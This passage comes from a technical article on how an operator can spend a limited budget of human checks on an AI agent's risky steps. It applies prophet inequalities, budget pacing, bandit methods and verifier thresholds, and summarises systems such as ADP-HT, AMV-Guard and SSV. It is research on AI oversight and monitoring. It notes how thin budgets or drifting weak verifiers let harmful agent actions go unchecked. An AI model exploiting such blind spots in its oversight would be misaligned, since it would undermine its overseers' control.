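Brustle, Perez-Salazar and Verdugo (2024), in *Splitting Guarantees for Prophet Inequalities via Nonlinear Systems*, use an equivalent recursion. The operator should check a step whenever v is at least V(t, j) − V(t, j−1). This difference is the shadow price introduced earlier, the value of keeping one more check for later. In the billing job it takes these values, in hours:

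| Steps still to come | 1 check left | 2 checks left | 3 checks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one check left and six steps to come, the operator should pass over an 8 and wait for a 20. With five steps to come, the threshold for using the last check falls just below 8 hours, so the operator should accept an 8. On the original billing run, this policy also collects all 36 hours. On the run that opens with three 8s, it checks the first two but skips the third, because the threshold is then 10.2 hours. If the six steps in the middle are worth 1 or 3 each, the operator still has that check when the 20s arrive, and collects 36 hours instead of 24.

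The calculation takes 36 numbers, one for each combination of twelve steps and three checks. No other online policy has a higher average for the same distributions. A rule with a good worst-case ratio isn't guaranteed to do as well. For one check and a distribution shared by all steps, *Prophet Secretary* (2017) notes that a rule by Correa and colleagues matches the best policy's worst-case ratio, but that it is unclear whether the rule also matches the best policy's result on every distribution. A designer with trustworthy records should therefore compute the policy, even if another rule has the same worst-case ratio.

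The comparison with a prophet then measures the value of knowing the future. As Bayrak and colleagues put it, a higher ratio means that perfect information is less valuable. In the billing job, the threshold of 8 averages 3.5 hours less than the hindsight optimum. A better policy could recover 1.9 of those hours. The other 1.7 are lost because the policy can't see ahead, and the operator can reduce that loss only with better information, such as a plan in which the agent lists its risky steps before it starts.

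Comparing a rule with the best online policy tests it more directly. Researchers call this benchmark the philosopher, who can calculate without limit but cannot see the future. In the example with values of 1 and 100, the operator gets as much as the philosopher, so the fact that it gets only half as much as the prophet is due entirely to the prophet's foresight.

The philosopher benchmark matters most when the best policy is too hard to compute. With many specialised checkers, the calculation has to cover every combination of checkers still free. Sun, Tang and Wang (2025), in *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities*, study a problem of this form, in which items go to people who arrive one at a time. Here, the items would be checkers and the people would be steps. If each extra checker on a step adds no more than it would have added to a smaller group, a fast algorithm can guarantee a fixed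 share above one half of the philosopher's result, whereas no rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's.

### Thin or mistaken records

The guarantees change with what the operator knows. For one check they are as follows:

| What the operator knows | Guaranteed share of the hindsight optimum |
|---|---|
| The distribution at each step, in a fixed order | 0.5 |
| One past value for each step | 0.5 |
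| Each distribution, with steps in random order | best known 0.688, at most 0.723 |
| One distribution shared by all steps | 0.745 |
| Only that the order is random | 0.368 |

According to *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026), Hill and Kertz's 1982 work identified the exact limit for each number of steps, and Kertz showed in 1986 that the optimum approaches 1.3415 times the best policy's result, which gives the policy a share of about 0.745. Correa and colleagues later found thresholds that always reach this share. For three checks, Brustle and colleagues prove that a share of about 0.865 is achievable in long runs, and numerical results in *Tightness without Counterexamples* (Jiang, Ma and Zhang, 2022) put the true limit near 0.88.

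Separate records for each step carry a lower guarantee than one pooled distribution, 0.5 instead of 0.745, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible set of distributions, including the example with values of 1 and 100. For any particular job, though, separate records can only help the best policy. If they showed that a 20 nearly always comes at step 11, the operator would save a check for it.

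#### One past run

A single past run is enough to guarantee one half. Rubinstein and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value from that run and check the first step in the new run that exceeds it. Each step's value must have the same distribution in both runs.

We can see why this works by drawing two values for each step and tossing a coin to decide which belongs to the old run and which to the new. We then sort all the values from highest to lowest. The prophet collects the highest value if it fell in the new run, a chance of 1/2, and the second highest if it fell in the new run and the highest fell in the old one, a chance of 1/4. The operator collects at least the highest value if it fell in the new run and the second highest fell in the old one, a chance of 1/4. If the top two both fell in the new run and the third fell in the old one, a chance of 1/8, the operator collects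 at least the second highest. Each of the operator's chances is half the prophet's for the same value. The coin tosses stop being independent once both values for one step have appeared in the list, but Rubinstein and colleagues show that the operator still gets at least half of what the prophet gets.

This guarantee holds even if an opponent sees all the values and then chooses their order. But the rule leaves the check unused in half of all runs, because the highest value is as likely to be in the old run as in the new one. An operator should use the leftover check on the last step.

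More records help only if the operator keeps track of where each value came from. Ezra (2024), in *Prophet Inequality from Samples*, proves that no rule can guarantee one half when the operator has a larger set of unlabelled samples. The best rule that uses a value of fixed rank in the set as its threshold guarantees 0.433. With labelled records, the operator can always keep one value per step, ignore the rest, and recover the guarantee of one half, so logs should record the step as well as the value. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* (2025) cites a result that roughly 1/ε² labelled samples per step, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to come within ε of the best guarantee. For k checks, samples alone give a guarantee that approaches 1 at a rate of 1/√k, according to *A Bicriterion Concentration Inequality and Prophet Inequalities for k-Fold Matroid Unions* (2024).

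#### A forecast that may be wrong

Past records can also be a poor guide to new jobs, for instance after the agent's model changes. If all twelve steps of a new job are worth 3, an operator with a threshold of 8 collects nothing. *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior* studies this risk when there is one check and all values come from the same distribution. A rule that relies entirely on its forecast can reach a share of 0.745 if the forecast is right, but it has no guaranteed share if the forecast can be arbitrarily wrong. Small errors are less serious because the loss grows in proportion to the error.

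The proposed remedy is to check a step only if it is at least as valuable as every earlier step and also clears a threshold based on the forecast. The operator checks nothing at first, and later ignores the forecast and checks any step that meets the first condition. To guarantee a share of 0.3 however bad the forecast is, the operator would skip about the first 17% of the run and ignore the forecast after about 61%. In a twelve-step run, the operator would use the forecast from about step 3 to step 7. This rule gives a better trade-off than choosing at random between trusting and ignoring the forecast. A parallel paper by Kehne and Kesselheim shows that no rule can achieve both the full 0.745 with a correct forecast and the full guarantee without one.

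#### Random order only

That full guarantee without a forecast is 1/e, or about 0.368. It comes from the secretary problem, where the operator knows only the number of steps, n, and that they arrive in random order. The best rule is to observe the first n/e steps without checking any, then check the first step that exceeds them all. In the billing job, the operator would watch four steps, see nothing above 3, and use the check on the 8 at step 5, leaving the 20 at step 11 unchecked.

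The random-order assumption fits an agent's work poorly, because the most harmful errors tend to come late. When they do, the rule is likely to use its check on the first moderately risky step.

When checks use different amounts of the budget, random order guarantees a much smaller share of the best possible value. Balkanski, Chatzitheodorou and colleagues (2026), in *The Knapsack Secretary Problem is Strictly Harder Than the Secretary Problem*, raised the best known guarantee from 0.153 to 0.178 and proved that no algorithm can guarantee 1/e. Garbea, Patel and Pountourakis independently proved a slightly lower upper limit, about 0.364.

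The proof by Balkanski and colleagues uses runs that mix many small items with a few large ones that each use the whole budget and are worth far more than all the small ones together. The small items could be one-minute tests, and a large one could be a full audit. In case no audit is ever worth running, the operator has to start running tests early enough to collect a fair share of their value. But a single test leaves too little budget for an audit, and the most valuable audit may still be to come. Under the improved rule, the operator only observes for a while, then looks for one item more valuable than anything in that opening stretch. If none appears, the operator fills the budget with the small items that offer the most value per unit of budget.

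## How should one budget be shared over many runs?

The engineer who checks the billing job probably has other agents' work to check too. If every run gets three checks, a quiet run doesn't need all of them and a dangerous run needs more. A shared budget lets the operator move checks from quiet runs to dangerous ones.

In the history from the last section, sharing the budget across runs gains more than perfect foresight within each run. With three checks for each run, the best online policy averaged 25.0 hours per run, and a prophet averaged 26.6. If the company instead has 3,000 checks to share across 1,000 runs, it can check every 20, every 8 and about one in six of the 3s, which averages about 12 × (0.05 × 20 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.05 × 3) = 28.2 hours per run.

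### A price that follows spending

An operator who could see all the jobs in advance could find the right shadow price by trial and error. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) does this to divide a fixed amount of computation among many questions. The method tries a price and adds up the computation the questions would use at that price. It raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if the total falls short, halving the range of possible prices each time.

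One price is enough because a budget limit can be turned into a charge. Let v_t be the value of the t-th possible check and c_t its cost, and let x_t be 1 if the operator buys it and 0 otherwise. The operator wants the largest total value with total cost no higher than the budget B. The Lagrangian, a standard tool for such problems, charges λ for each unit spent and credits the operator with λ for each unit in the budget:

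L = Σ x_t (v_t − λc_t) + λB

For a fixed λ, each term in the sum involves only one check, so the operator can decide on each check separately and should buy it if v_t is greater than λc_t. With those choices, the total is

D(λ) = Σ max(v_t − λc_t, 0) + λB

This is never less than the hindsight optimum, because any set of checks within the budget uses at most B. The best price is the one that minimizes this upper bound.

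An online operator can move towards that price after each decision. If there will be T possible checks, the plan is to spend an average of ρ = B/T on each. The part of D that belongs to check t changes with λ at a rate of ρ − c_t x_t. Moving the price a little in the direction that lowers D gives

λ_(t+1) = max{0, λ_t + η(c_t x_t − ρ)}

where η sets how far the price moves. The price rises when the operator spends more than planned and falls when the operator spends less.

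Suppose the engineer has 30 hours a month, and the company's agents take 60 risky steps a month, so the plan allows half an hour per step. The price starts at 5 hours of clean-up per hour of the engineer's time, and η is 2. The first four steps might go like this:

| Step | Value of a check | Engineer's hours | Price | Price × cost | Decision | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 5 | check | 6 |
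| 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | skip | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 10 | check | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | check | 8 |

The checks at steps 2 and 4 are both worth 5 hours, but the one at step 4 takes half as long. The operator therefore runs only the check at step 4, even though the price is higher by then.

After four steps, the engineer has spent 3.5 hours, and the plan was 2. The price has risen by 3, which is η times the 1.5 hours of overspending. Because the price rises with overspending, it limits how far spending can get ahead of plan. If no check saves more than 20 hours per hour of the engineer's time, the operator stops requesting checks when the price reaches 20, which happens once spending is 7.5 hours ahead. One last two-hour check could add 1.5 hours to that, so spending is never more than 9 hours ahead.

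The Lagrangian keeps spending within the budget only on average. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (Pillai, 2026) derives the same rule for choosing which users see an advertisement, and adds a test that the remaining budget covers each purchase. An operator with a hard cap on spending also needs that test.

The value that the operator compares with the price should include the chance that the step is wrong, the chance of a repair and the harm of an error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared a ranking by risk alone with one that also used the chance of repair, the impact and the cost. With a budget for reviewing 20% of outputs, the two rankings nearly tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. But they caught different errors, and the fuller ranking left less remaining exposure. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can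 fix.

### What pacing guarantees

This is the kind of rule for which Balseiro and colleagues proved the square-root bound on regret mentioned earlier. Besides independent tasks from one distribution and a budget that grows with their number, the bound needs limits on the value and cost of each check, and the operator must see both before deciding. The regret is then at most

C₁ + C₂ηT + C₃/η

where the C's don't depend on T. If η is large, the price overreacts to individual tasks, which adds to the middle term. If η is small, the operator takes a long time to correct a bad starting price, which adds to the last term. Setting η in proportion to 1/√T balances the two, and regret then grows as √T.

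Even an algorithm that knows the distribution cannot improve on √T regret for every distribution. The hard case has three possible outcomes, one with a probability of about 1/√T, so the distribution changes with the length of the stream. This is why a rule can still have bounded regret when the values and their probabilities stay fixed, as in the last section.

On an adversarial stream, the same algorithm guarantees at least 1/α of the hindsight optimum as the stream grows long. Here α is the largest possible cost of one check divided by the planned spending per step, or 1 if that is larger. In the engineer's case, α is 2/0.5 = 4. If every check costs one unit and the budget covers one step in ten, α is 10. In that second case, the rising threshold from the worst-case section achieves a better factor of 4.0 when values range from 1 to 20, but the operator has to know those limits. Pacing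 doesn't require them, and it also does well on ordinary streams.

Balseiro and colleagues also proved a regret bound that suits agent runs well. They divide the stream into cycles of q tasks. Tasks in the same cycle can depend on each other in any way, but the cycles must be independent and follow the same distribution. With a suitable η, regret grows as √(qT). An operator can treat a twelve-step run as one cycle, provided that the runs meet these conditions and checks don't change later steps. Dependence between the steps then raises the order of the bound by a factor of √12, or about 3.5.

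Regret can be small even on an adversarial stream if the benchmark is less demanding. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the operator with a set of F rival rules that all spend at roughly the same pace. D is the largest gap, at any point, between a rival's total spending so far and a common spending plan. Regret against the best rival grows only as D√(log F) if the operator sees values and costs in advance and can buy fractions of a check, and if value never exceeds a fixed multiple of cost.

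For example, suppose steps from two agents alternate and the budget covers half of them. One rival rule checks only the first agent's steps, and the other checks only the second's. The number of checks they have made never differs by more than one, so the operator's regret stays below a constant however long the stream is. But if one rival makes all its checks in the first half of the month and the other makes all its checks in the second half, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to T.

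### When values and costs must be learned

An operator may not know what a new type of check saves, or how much of the budget it uses, until after trying it. Researchers call this problem *bandits with knapsacks*. A bandit is a slot machine with several arms, and the player has to pull them to learn which pays best. In the knapsack version, every pull also uses up some of a limited budget, so testing a poor arm leaves less for a good one.

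If each arm's results come from a fixed distribution and the budget grows in proportion to T, an algorithm can keep regret to about √(KT) for K arms, up to logarithmic factors. The bound for an operator choosing among four types of check would therefore be about twice the bound for a single type.

*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where an adversary chooses the results. Its benchmark is the best fixed mix of actions, such as checking half of all jobs at random. The paper uses an example to show why even this is hard to match, scaled here to 100 jobs and 50 checks. A check on any of the first 50 jobs saves 1 hour. On the last 50 jobs, either every check saves 2 hours or every check saves nothing.

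If the later checks save nothing, the best fixed mix is to check every job until the budget runs out, which saves 50 hours. If the later checks save 2 hours each, the best fixed mix is to check half of all jobs, which saves 25 + 50 = 75 hours. The operator has to decide how many checks to use in the first half without knowing which case applies. The best choice is 40, which saves 40 hours in the first case and 60 in the second. In both cases, the best fixed mix saves 1.25 times as much.

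Immorlica and colleagues extend this example to prove that the factor any algorithm can guarantee must grow with the length of the stream, at least as fast as log T. Their algorithm achieves that rate. The factor doesn't have to grow if the budget grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer, 2022) shows that the factor is then at most the largest cost in one round divided by the planned spending per round. This is the same α that limits pacing when values are visible, although the benchmark here is the weaker fixed mix.

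Past records can replace some of this learning. On a large advertising dataset, Pillai found that methods trained on past data needed about 7,500 observations to outperform a method that learned while spending. With fewer, the trained methods failed or gave unreliable results. The threshold for checks will be different, but a company with only a few dozen reviewed runs will probably still need to learn as it spends.

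### Pricing calls that could end the service

Qin and colleagues built a system called ADP-HT for the problem described earlier, in which a developer with a fixed budget chooses which models to call and when to retry. Service ends once spending reaches or exceeds the budget, but the last call still counts if it succeeds.

ADP-HT gives each model a score:

score = chance of solving the task − λ × (cost estimate / task allowance)

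Suppose one model has a 60% chance of success and an estimated cost of half the allowance, while a stronger model has an 85% chance and an estimated cost of twice the allowance. At a price of 0.1, their scores are 0.55 and 0.65, so ADP-HT calls the stronger model. At a price of 0.25, the scores are 0.475 and 0.35, so it calls the weaker one. ADP-HT estimates the chances of success from earlier calls, and it raises the estimate for models it has tried less often on similar tasks so that it keeps learning about them.

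**The token estimate** is deliberately high, to guard against unusually long answers. ADP-HT divides possible answer lengths into a few intervals (four in the main tests). At the upper edge of each interval, it estimates the chance that the answer will be longer. It then budgets for the shortest of these lengths at which that chance is within a set tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 10% and an answer has a 30% chance of exceeding 1,000 tokens and an 8% chance of exceeding 2,000, ADP-HT budgets for 2,000 tokens.

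More intervals make the estimate finer, but ADP-HT then has to learn more probabilities from the same number of calls. With four intervals, the estimate covered the actual charge on 98.8% of calls for MATH500 (mathematics problems) and 87.6% for GPQA (graduate-level science questions). With 32 intervals, coverage on GPQA fell to 71.5%, below the target of 76%.

**The dual-pace controller** adjusts the price quickly and the allowance slowly. After each call, it compares the charge with the allowance for that attempt and multiplies the price by e raised to η × (charge/allowance − 1). With η at 0.05, a charge of three times the allowance raises the price by about 10%. The controller also compares a moving average of recent charges with an equal share of the remaining budget, and raises the next task's allowance if the average is lower.

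**The retry gate** allows another call on a failed task only if the best available score clears a minimum. That minimum rises with the number of failures and with any spending above the task's allowance. This prevents one hard task from using money that could pay to solve several easier ones.

At the smallest budget of $0.025, ADP-HT solved an average of 216.2 of 400 MATH500 problems and 85.0 of 358 GPQA questions. The best comparator, a method from *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution* (Poon, Dai and colleagues, 2025), solved 100.8 and 29.8. The MATH500 result varied widely between the five repetitions, with a standard deviation of 83.8 problems. At the largest budgets, ADP-HT's lead over the best budget-aware comparator shrank to 2.6 problems on MATH500 and 4.6 questions on GPQA.

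The retry gate contributed more than the slower part of the controller, which adjusts the allowance multiplier. At a budget of $0.05, removing the gate reduced the average number of solved tasks over three repetitions from 291.3 to 192.3 on MATH500 and from 129.7 to 63.0 on GPQA. Keeping the multiplier fixed reduced the averages only to 286.3 and 117.0.

RouterBench, a public benchmark with stored answers from eleven models, allows only one call per task. On this benchmark, ADP-HT came first at 10 of 14 budgets and was at most 2.8% behind the leader at the other four. Replacing ADP-HT's cautious cost estimate with an average lowered its score from 15,989 to 14,774 at a budget of $5. At $80 the two versions scored almost the same, because the budget was large enough to reach every task.

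In the commercial test of 844 coding problems, ADP-HT solved 682 for $0.81, while the default setting of OpenRouter's AutoRouter service solved 623 for $22.86. ADP-HT's cost leaves out the calls it made beforehand to learn from 211 other problems. AutoRouter's cost-saving setting had solved 372 problems by the time it had spent $0.81, but it finished the whole set with 732 solved for $1.62, more than ADP-HT solved at any budget. Failed connections and credit issues affected ADP-HT at the larger budgets, and each budget was tested only once.

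Qin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the cost estimate but give no guarantee on the number of tasks solved. In simulations small enough to calculate the best policy, ADP-HT reached 92% to 98% of the best possible average. In the tests, ADP-HT also received a reliable verdict on every answer without using any of the budget, which a company paying for checks wouldn't have.

### Why many runs are easier than one

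The conditions for pacing are much easier to meet across a month of work than within one run. A one-hour check uses a third of a three-hour budget for a single run, but only a thirtieth of the engineer's month. One bad purchase therefore does less damage, and later tasks give the price time to recover. The links between tasks are also weaker. A repair to the billing function can change every later step of the billing job, but it usually has no effect on an agent that is updating the company's website. (Pacing is possible within a run too, but there are far fewer decisions over which to correct the price.)

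The guarantees can still fail when the workload drifts. Balseiro and colleagues show that regret may grow in proportion to T even if the distribution changes only once. Replacing the agent's model halfway through the month could cause such a change. If the new model makes more harmful mistakes, the operator should have saved more of the budget for it, but a price based on the first half of the month could not have reflected that. If an adversary alters only r tasks in an otherwise stable stream, regret grows as √T or r, whichever is larger.

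Pacing is better at keeping spending under control when prices change. *ParetoBandit* (2026) tested a model router on a stream in which one model's price dropped sharply partway through. The shadow price fell and the router used that model more often. When costs went up, the shadow price rose again. A version with the same learning method but no pacing rule spent 2.6 to 5.5 times its target in the tightest setting.

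Heavy-tailed costs are a problem even when the workload is stable. *TraceLab* (2026) found that a coding-agent session cost $9.70 on average but only $0.61 at the median, and one session in a hundred cost at least $178. Checks that reread or repeat a whole session may have similarly uneven costs. If a check costs $178 when the plan assumed an average of $9.70, α is about 18, so the worst-case guarantee falls to about one-eighteenth of the optimum.

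Better descriptions of the task may not make these costs predictable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that when the same agent repeated a coding problem, its most expensive run generally cost about twice as much as its cheapest. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), changing how a task was described had no measurable effect on the variation between runs, which grew almost in proportion to the average cost per run.

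Average costs can mislead when one call may end service, as an example from Qin and colleagues shows. A developer has a budget of 7.5 and two models. The risky model always solves the task and costs 1 on 80% of calls, but 9 on the rest. The predictable model solves 75% of tasks and always costs 4. The risky model succeeds more often and costs less on average (2.6), so a score based on averages always ranks it first. By their formula, that ranking is correct with one or two tasks left, but with three to six left the developer should call the predictable model first. With three left, doing so solves 2.55 tasks on average, compared with 2.44 for using the risky model throughout. With seven or more left, the developer should again start with the risky model, because the money saved on each ordinary call can pay for more attempts.

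Budgets that refill unpredictably need extra caution, as when a cancelled meeting gives a reviewer an extra hour. *Bayesian Online Multiple Testing* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard rules tend to rely too heavily on future refills, so their regret can grow in proportion to T. When the possible costs form a fixed list, keeping a small reserve that grows with the logarithm of T reduces regret to about (log T)².

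## What if a check's worth is known only after paying for it?

In the billing job, checking the script at step 11 is worth 20 hours on average. There is a 25% chance that the script is wrong, in which case the check averts 80 hours of expected loss. Otherwise it averts nothing. The operator can find out which case applies only by running the check. With knapsack and prophet rules, the decision-maker sees an item's value before deciding whether to take it, so it isn't obvious that their guarantees carry over.

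### What a noisy score does to the guarantees

The guarantees of prophet inequalities do carry over, but against a weaker benchmark. *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities* (Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn, 2001) proves that every classical prophet inequality for independent values still holds when the decision-maker sees only a noisy version of each value. The operator replaces each unknown value with its average given the score, such as 20 hours at step 11, and applies the usual rule to these averages. If the steps are independent, which is doubtful for agent runs, the operator can still guarantee half of the prophet's average with one check and 0.674 of it with three.

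The prophet in this result sees every score in advance but doesn't know which steps are wrong. The 36 hours in the billing job are this kind of benchmark, because the values in that row are averages. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (Kim and Perchet, 2026) proved that the operator's share can fall to zero under any rule if the prophet knows the true values.

Suppose, for example, that a run has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of containing an error, and the weak score is the same for all of them. An operator with one check finds an error 1% of the time. A prophet who knows where the errors are finds one whenever the run contains any, which is 63% of the time. The operator's success rate is less than 2% of the prophet's, and that share keeps falling for longer runs with rarer errors. The operator can close this gap with a better weak score, but not with better timing.

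Kim and Perchet get a guarantee by assuming that each step has visible features, such as the type of command and the number of files it touches, and that the true value is a weighted sum of them. Their rule uses some early steps to estimate the weights. It then makes a deliberately low estimate of each later step's value and picks the first step whose estimate reaches a level that only one step in n should reach. If all n steps share one distribution, the rule's share approaches 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) in long runs, provided the best value doesn't shrink too quickly as runs get longer. The rule needs a free measurement of every early step, with errors that average out to zero, so a weak score that is consistently too generous would not work.

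Pandora's problem is a standard economic model of paying to learn a value. A searcher faces closed boxes with known odds, pays to open some of them and keeps one prize. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes Weitzman's solution, which gives each box a reservation value. If the best prize already found equals this value, the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost. For example, a box that holds 0 or 2 with equal chances and costs 0.25 to open has a reservation value of 1.5. The searcher opens boxes from the highest reservation value down and stops once an open prize beats the reservation value of every closed box. An engineer could use this rule to test several drafts of the billing function and keep the best.

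*Online Pandora's Boxes and Bandits* (2019) shows how to convert a threshold rule for the prophet problem into a rule for boxes that arrive one at a time and cost money to open. In its benchmark, too, the value inside a box is known only after the box is opened.

Both models require the searcher to open a box before taking the prize, but an agent's step can go ahead without a check. The variant with nonobligatory inspection is closer to the agent's case because the searcher may take a box unopened. Opening a box first then helps only if the contents might change the searcher's choice.

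### When a check can pay at all

Wang and colleagues work out when a check can change the decision by enough to cover its price. The operator can let the agent act, stop it, or pay for a check first. For the billing script, let the quantities be these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the script is wrong | 0.25 |
| θ | harm of running a wrong script | 100 hours |
| κ | cost of stopping the agent and correcting the records by hand | 10 hours |
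| c | price of a check | 1 hour |
| r | chance that the engineer's verdict is right | 0.9 |

The engineer approves the script with probability π = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An approved script still has a chance p⁺ = 0.025/0.70 (about 0.036) of being wrong. Without a check, running the script costs 25 hours on average, so the operator should stop the agent at a cost of 10. A check is better than stopping if

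c < π(κ − θp⁺)

The right-hand side is 0.70 × (10 − 3.6), or about 4.5 hours. Approval happens 70% of the time, and each approval replaces a certain loss of 10 hours with an expected loss of 3.6 hours. The check takes 1 hour, so it is worth running.

If we keep everything else fixed and change only the harm, the best decision changes twice:

| Harm of running a wrong script | Best decision |
|---|---|
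| Below 17.8 hours | Run it unchecked |
| 17.8 to 240 hours | Check it, and run it if the engineer approves |
| Above 240 hours | Stop the agent without checking |

Below 13.3 hours, the check is worth nothing, because the operator would run the script even after the engineer rejected it. Above 240 hours, even an approved script is too risky for the check to be worthwhile. If the engineer never made mistakes, this upper limit would disappear, as long as a check took less than (1 − p)κ, which is 7.5 hours here.

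The earlier value formula (chance of error × chance of repair × harm) applies to an agent that goes ahead unless a check leads to a repair, and it grows without limit as the harm grows. If the operator can always stop the agent and lose only 10 hours, no check is worth more than 10 hours, however harmful the error. The time lost by stopping is therefore a safe choice of v_max for the worst-case thresholds.

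Wang and colleagues tested the effect of harm by rescaling the losses while keeping the agent's memory and planned action the same. Their rule checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. In the high-loss cases, it let no harmful action through, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let harmful actions through in 64.2% of cases.

Two checks can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone. Suppose the script is safe only if two independent facts hold, each with a 20% chance of being false, and each check settles one fact for certain. The harm is still 100 hours, and stopping still loses 10. After confirming one fact, the operator faces a 20% risk, or 20 hours of expected loss, and would still stop, so the first check alone is worth nothing. But both facts hold 64% of the time, and confirming both then saves 10 hours,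 so the pair is worth 6.4 hours on average. A knapsack rule that adds up the values of separate checks would value the pair at zero.

This problem had a large effect on AMV-Guard, the system that Wang and colleagues built. With a rule that valued only one check at a time, AMV-Guard went ahead with 17% of safe actions on development data. When the rule could also look two checks ahead, that rose to 100%, and average spending on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21.

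In the main test on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for assistants that use tools, AMV-Guard spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. Neither policy let a harmful action through, excluding cases where the agent had chosen the wrong action to begin with. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, a reduced version of the system lowered the share of runs in which agents did harm from 19.5% without checks to 10.0%, but it also lowered the share of tasks they completed from 35.5% to 28.0%.

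### Accept, check or reject

Kiyani and colleagues study a simpler choice, which the operator makes at each step using only the weak score. The operator accepts the step, rejects it, or runs the strong check and follows its verdict. After a rejection, the agent tries again or moves on.

Suppose costs are measured in units of one check. Let a be the cost of accepting a wrong step and b the cost of rejecting a right one. If a calibrated score gives a step a chance w of being right, the expected costs are:

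- accept: a(1 − w)
- check: 1
- reject: bw

Two thresholds minimize the expected loss. The operator should reject steps that score below 1/b, accept those that score above 1 − 1/a, and check the rest. If a check takes 1 hour, a wrong acceptance wastes a = 20 hours and a wrong rejection wastes b = 5 hours, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.95.

This policy puts a price on each check but doesn't limit how many the operator runs. An operator with a fixed budget can use the shadow price in place of the actual price. At a shadow price of 2 hours, the range of scores that merit a check shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.9. At 4 hours, it narrows to the single score 0.8. At higher shadow prices, the operator should decide every step by its score, without checking.

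The average cost per step under the best policy is

V = average of min{1, a(1 − W), bW}

where W is the score of a random step. This formula shows how much a sharper score can save. Suppose half of all steps are right. If a calibrated scorer gives every step 0.5, the operator has to check everything, at a cost of 1 hour per step. Another calibrated scorer gives half the steps 0.98 and the other half 0.02. Accepting the first group costs 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 hours per step, and rejecting the second costs 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The average falls to 0.25 hours, without a single check.

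### Learning the thresholds from the checks

If the scores aren't calibrated, these formulas put the thresholds in the wrong places (miscalibration also raises the cost of hand-over rules). Selective Strong Verification (SSV), the algorithm by Kiyani and colleagues that controls two error rates, doesn't need calibrated scores. The operator sets a target α for the share of wrong steps accepted unchecked, and a target β for the share of right steps rejected unchecked. SSV then handles each step as follows:

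1. It compares the weak score with a reject threshold and an accept threshold.
2. If the score falls between them, it calls the strong verifier.
3. If the score falls outside them, it usually accepts or rejects the step on the score alone. With a small probability q, it calls the strong verifier anyway.
4. After any strong check, it follows the verdict and adjusts the thresholds.

SSV moves the accept threshold only when a check finds a step wrong. If the wrong step scored above the threshold, SSV raises the threshold by η(1 − α)/q, where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the step scored at or below the threshold, SSV lowers the threshold by ηα/q. In the middle region, where SSV checks everything, q is 1. The reject threshold follows the mirror image of this rule, moving when a check finds a step right.

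With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the accept threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09 when a random check finds a wrong step above it. The threshold falls by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 when a check in the middle region finds a wrong step. The rises and falls balance when one wrong step in ten scores above the threshold, which is the target. SSV checks only one in ten of the wrong steps in the accept region, so it divides by q to count each one ten times, which is called importance weighting.

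Without the random checks, a bad threshold could stay in place forever. Suppose an update to the weak verifier makes it give almost every step a score of 0.97. An operator who never checked high-scoring steps would accept almost everything, see no errors and have no reason to change the threshold.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong steps accepted unchecked is at most

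α + (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq)

where N is the number of wrong steps so far. The same bound holds for wrong rejections, with β in place of α and right steps in place of wrong ones. Because the bound holds for any stream, it still applies when the result of a check changes the later steps, whereas prophet inequalities need independent values.

The bound becomes useful only after many steps, because N counts only the wrong ones. With the settings above and δ = 0.05, the extra terms add up to 0.43 after 1,000 wrong steps, so a target of 10% guarantees only an upper limit of 53%. After 100,000 wrong steps, the extra terms add up to 0.03. If the agent gets one step in twenty wrong, it takes two million steps to reach 100,000 wrong ones. The guarantee therefore suits a company with a large, steady stream of work and is useless for a single run of twelve steps.

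The lack of a spending limit matters most when the weak score is uninformative. If α and β are both 0.1, SSV can then accept only about 10% of steps and reject about 10% without checking them, so it has to send the other 80% to the engineer, whatever the budget.

Random checks in the accept region serve partly to gather information, and the older theory of label-efficient prediction studies how much information a forecaster needs. The forecaster guesses each item in a sequence and can request the true value only a limited number of times. In *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) found matching upper and lower bounds on the forecaster's excess error for a fixed number of requests. They also proved that the average excess error can shrink to zero even if the number of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of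 items.

In that theory, a request comes too late to correct the guess, but an engineer's check can both provide information and prevent the error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) shows that queries revealing the best action before the decision can reduce regret considerably. For 10,000 rounds, 1,000 queries, two possible actions and losses between 0 and 1, its bound on regret is about 139. The part of the bound that follows the usual label-efficient rate would give about 745. An operator who can choose when to check should therefore check a step before the agent carries it out rather than in a later audit.

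### Tests on Sudoku and mathematics

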